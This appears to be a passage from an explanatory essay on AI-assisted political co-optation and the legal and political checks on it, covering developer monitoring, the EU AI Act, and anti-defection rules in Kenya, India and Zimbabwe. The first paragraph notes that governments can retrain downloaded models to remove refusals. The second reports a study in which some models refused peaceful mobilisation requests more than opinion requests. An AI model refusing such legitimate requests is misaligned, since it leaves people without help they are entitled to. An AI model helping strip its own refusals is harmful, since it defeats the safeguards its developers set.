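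A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts, as OpenAI did with accounts used to write sales pitches for surveillance tools. But anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick and many other models, and the developer can't monitor or cut off a government that runs a copy on its own computers. The government can also retrain the copy to remove any remaining refusals, or choose a model that rarely refuses. Developers' rules therefore mostly restrict governments that need the best models and can only use them through the developer.

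Built-in refusals can even help a ruler. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in certain details. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country. They were also more reluctant to help people mobilise than to help them express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether Chinese regulation caused this. Whatever the cause, such a model might refuse to help an organiser call a meeting, while the officials trying to buy her off could use a different one.

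### What does the EU's AI Act forbid?

The EU's AI Act has banned several practices since 2 February 2025, and two of the bans seem relevant. The first covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision and causing, or being likely to cause, significant harm. A related clause covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The second covers social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to poor treatment in an unrelated area of life.

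A private offer could fall outside both bans. An organiser who receives an honest job offer can make an informed decision about it. The clause on exploiting people is more likely to apply if the system chose her because she had three children and no income, but a court would still have to find significant harm. The ban on social scoring covers unfavourable treatment, so it would apply more easily to a scheme that took benefits away from critics than to a bribe.

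The Act also classes many systems that decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. Their operators will have to keep records and ensure human oversight, which could expose an administrator that steered welfare towards organisers. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that considers protest organisers a security threat could try to rely on this exemption. The Act also doesn't bind foreign governments that use AI on their own citizens, or stop European companies from exporting systems that would be illegal at home. For most autocracies, it is therefore at best a model for laws their rulers would have to choose to adopt.

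### Older political checks

Long before AI, countries tried to limit the buying of politicians with measures such as public registers of appointments, contracts and officials' assets, which let journalists and auditors see who has received what. These registers work only if somebody independent can check them, and they miss cash and favours to relatives. Rulers can also use disclosure rules against their critics. Russia's "foreign agents" law of 2012 required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in politics to register, and the government used it to stigmatise and burden independent groups.

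Some constitutions limit how many posts a leader can hand out. Kenya's allows at most 22 cabinet secretaries. In 2023, President Ruto appointed 50 chief administrative secretaries to posts below the cabinet, but the High Court ruled the appointments unconstitutional. A limit like Kenya's makes it harder to reward many opponents, since each post given to an opponent is one fewer for an ally. A leader can still sometimes divide an opposition by offering a single vacant post.

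Other rules take away the seats of legislators who change parties after an election. India adopted such a law in 1985. In the state of Karnataka, 17 legislators lost their seats in 2019 after helping to bring down the government. The law had made defection slower and riskier, but voters re-elected most of those who then ran for the new ruling party.

In Zimbabwe, such a rule harmed the opposition it might have protected. Under the country's constitution, members of parliament lose their seats when the party they were elected for tells the speaker that they no longer belong to it. In October 2023, a man claiming to be the main opposition party's secretary-general wrote to the speaker that more than a dozen of its members had left. The party called him an impostor, but the speaker declared the members' seats vacant, and by-elections later helped the ruling party gain a two-thirds majority.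 Whoever controls the speaker, the courts and the party's official recognition can use a rule against defection to remove opposition members who never defected.

Such rules also don't apply to protest organisers, who usually have no seat to lose. If a private payment to one of them broke any law, it would more likely be an ordinary bribery law, and the ruler who made the payment would usually control the prosecutors.
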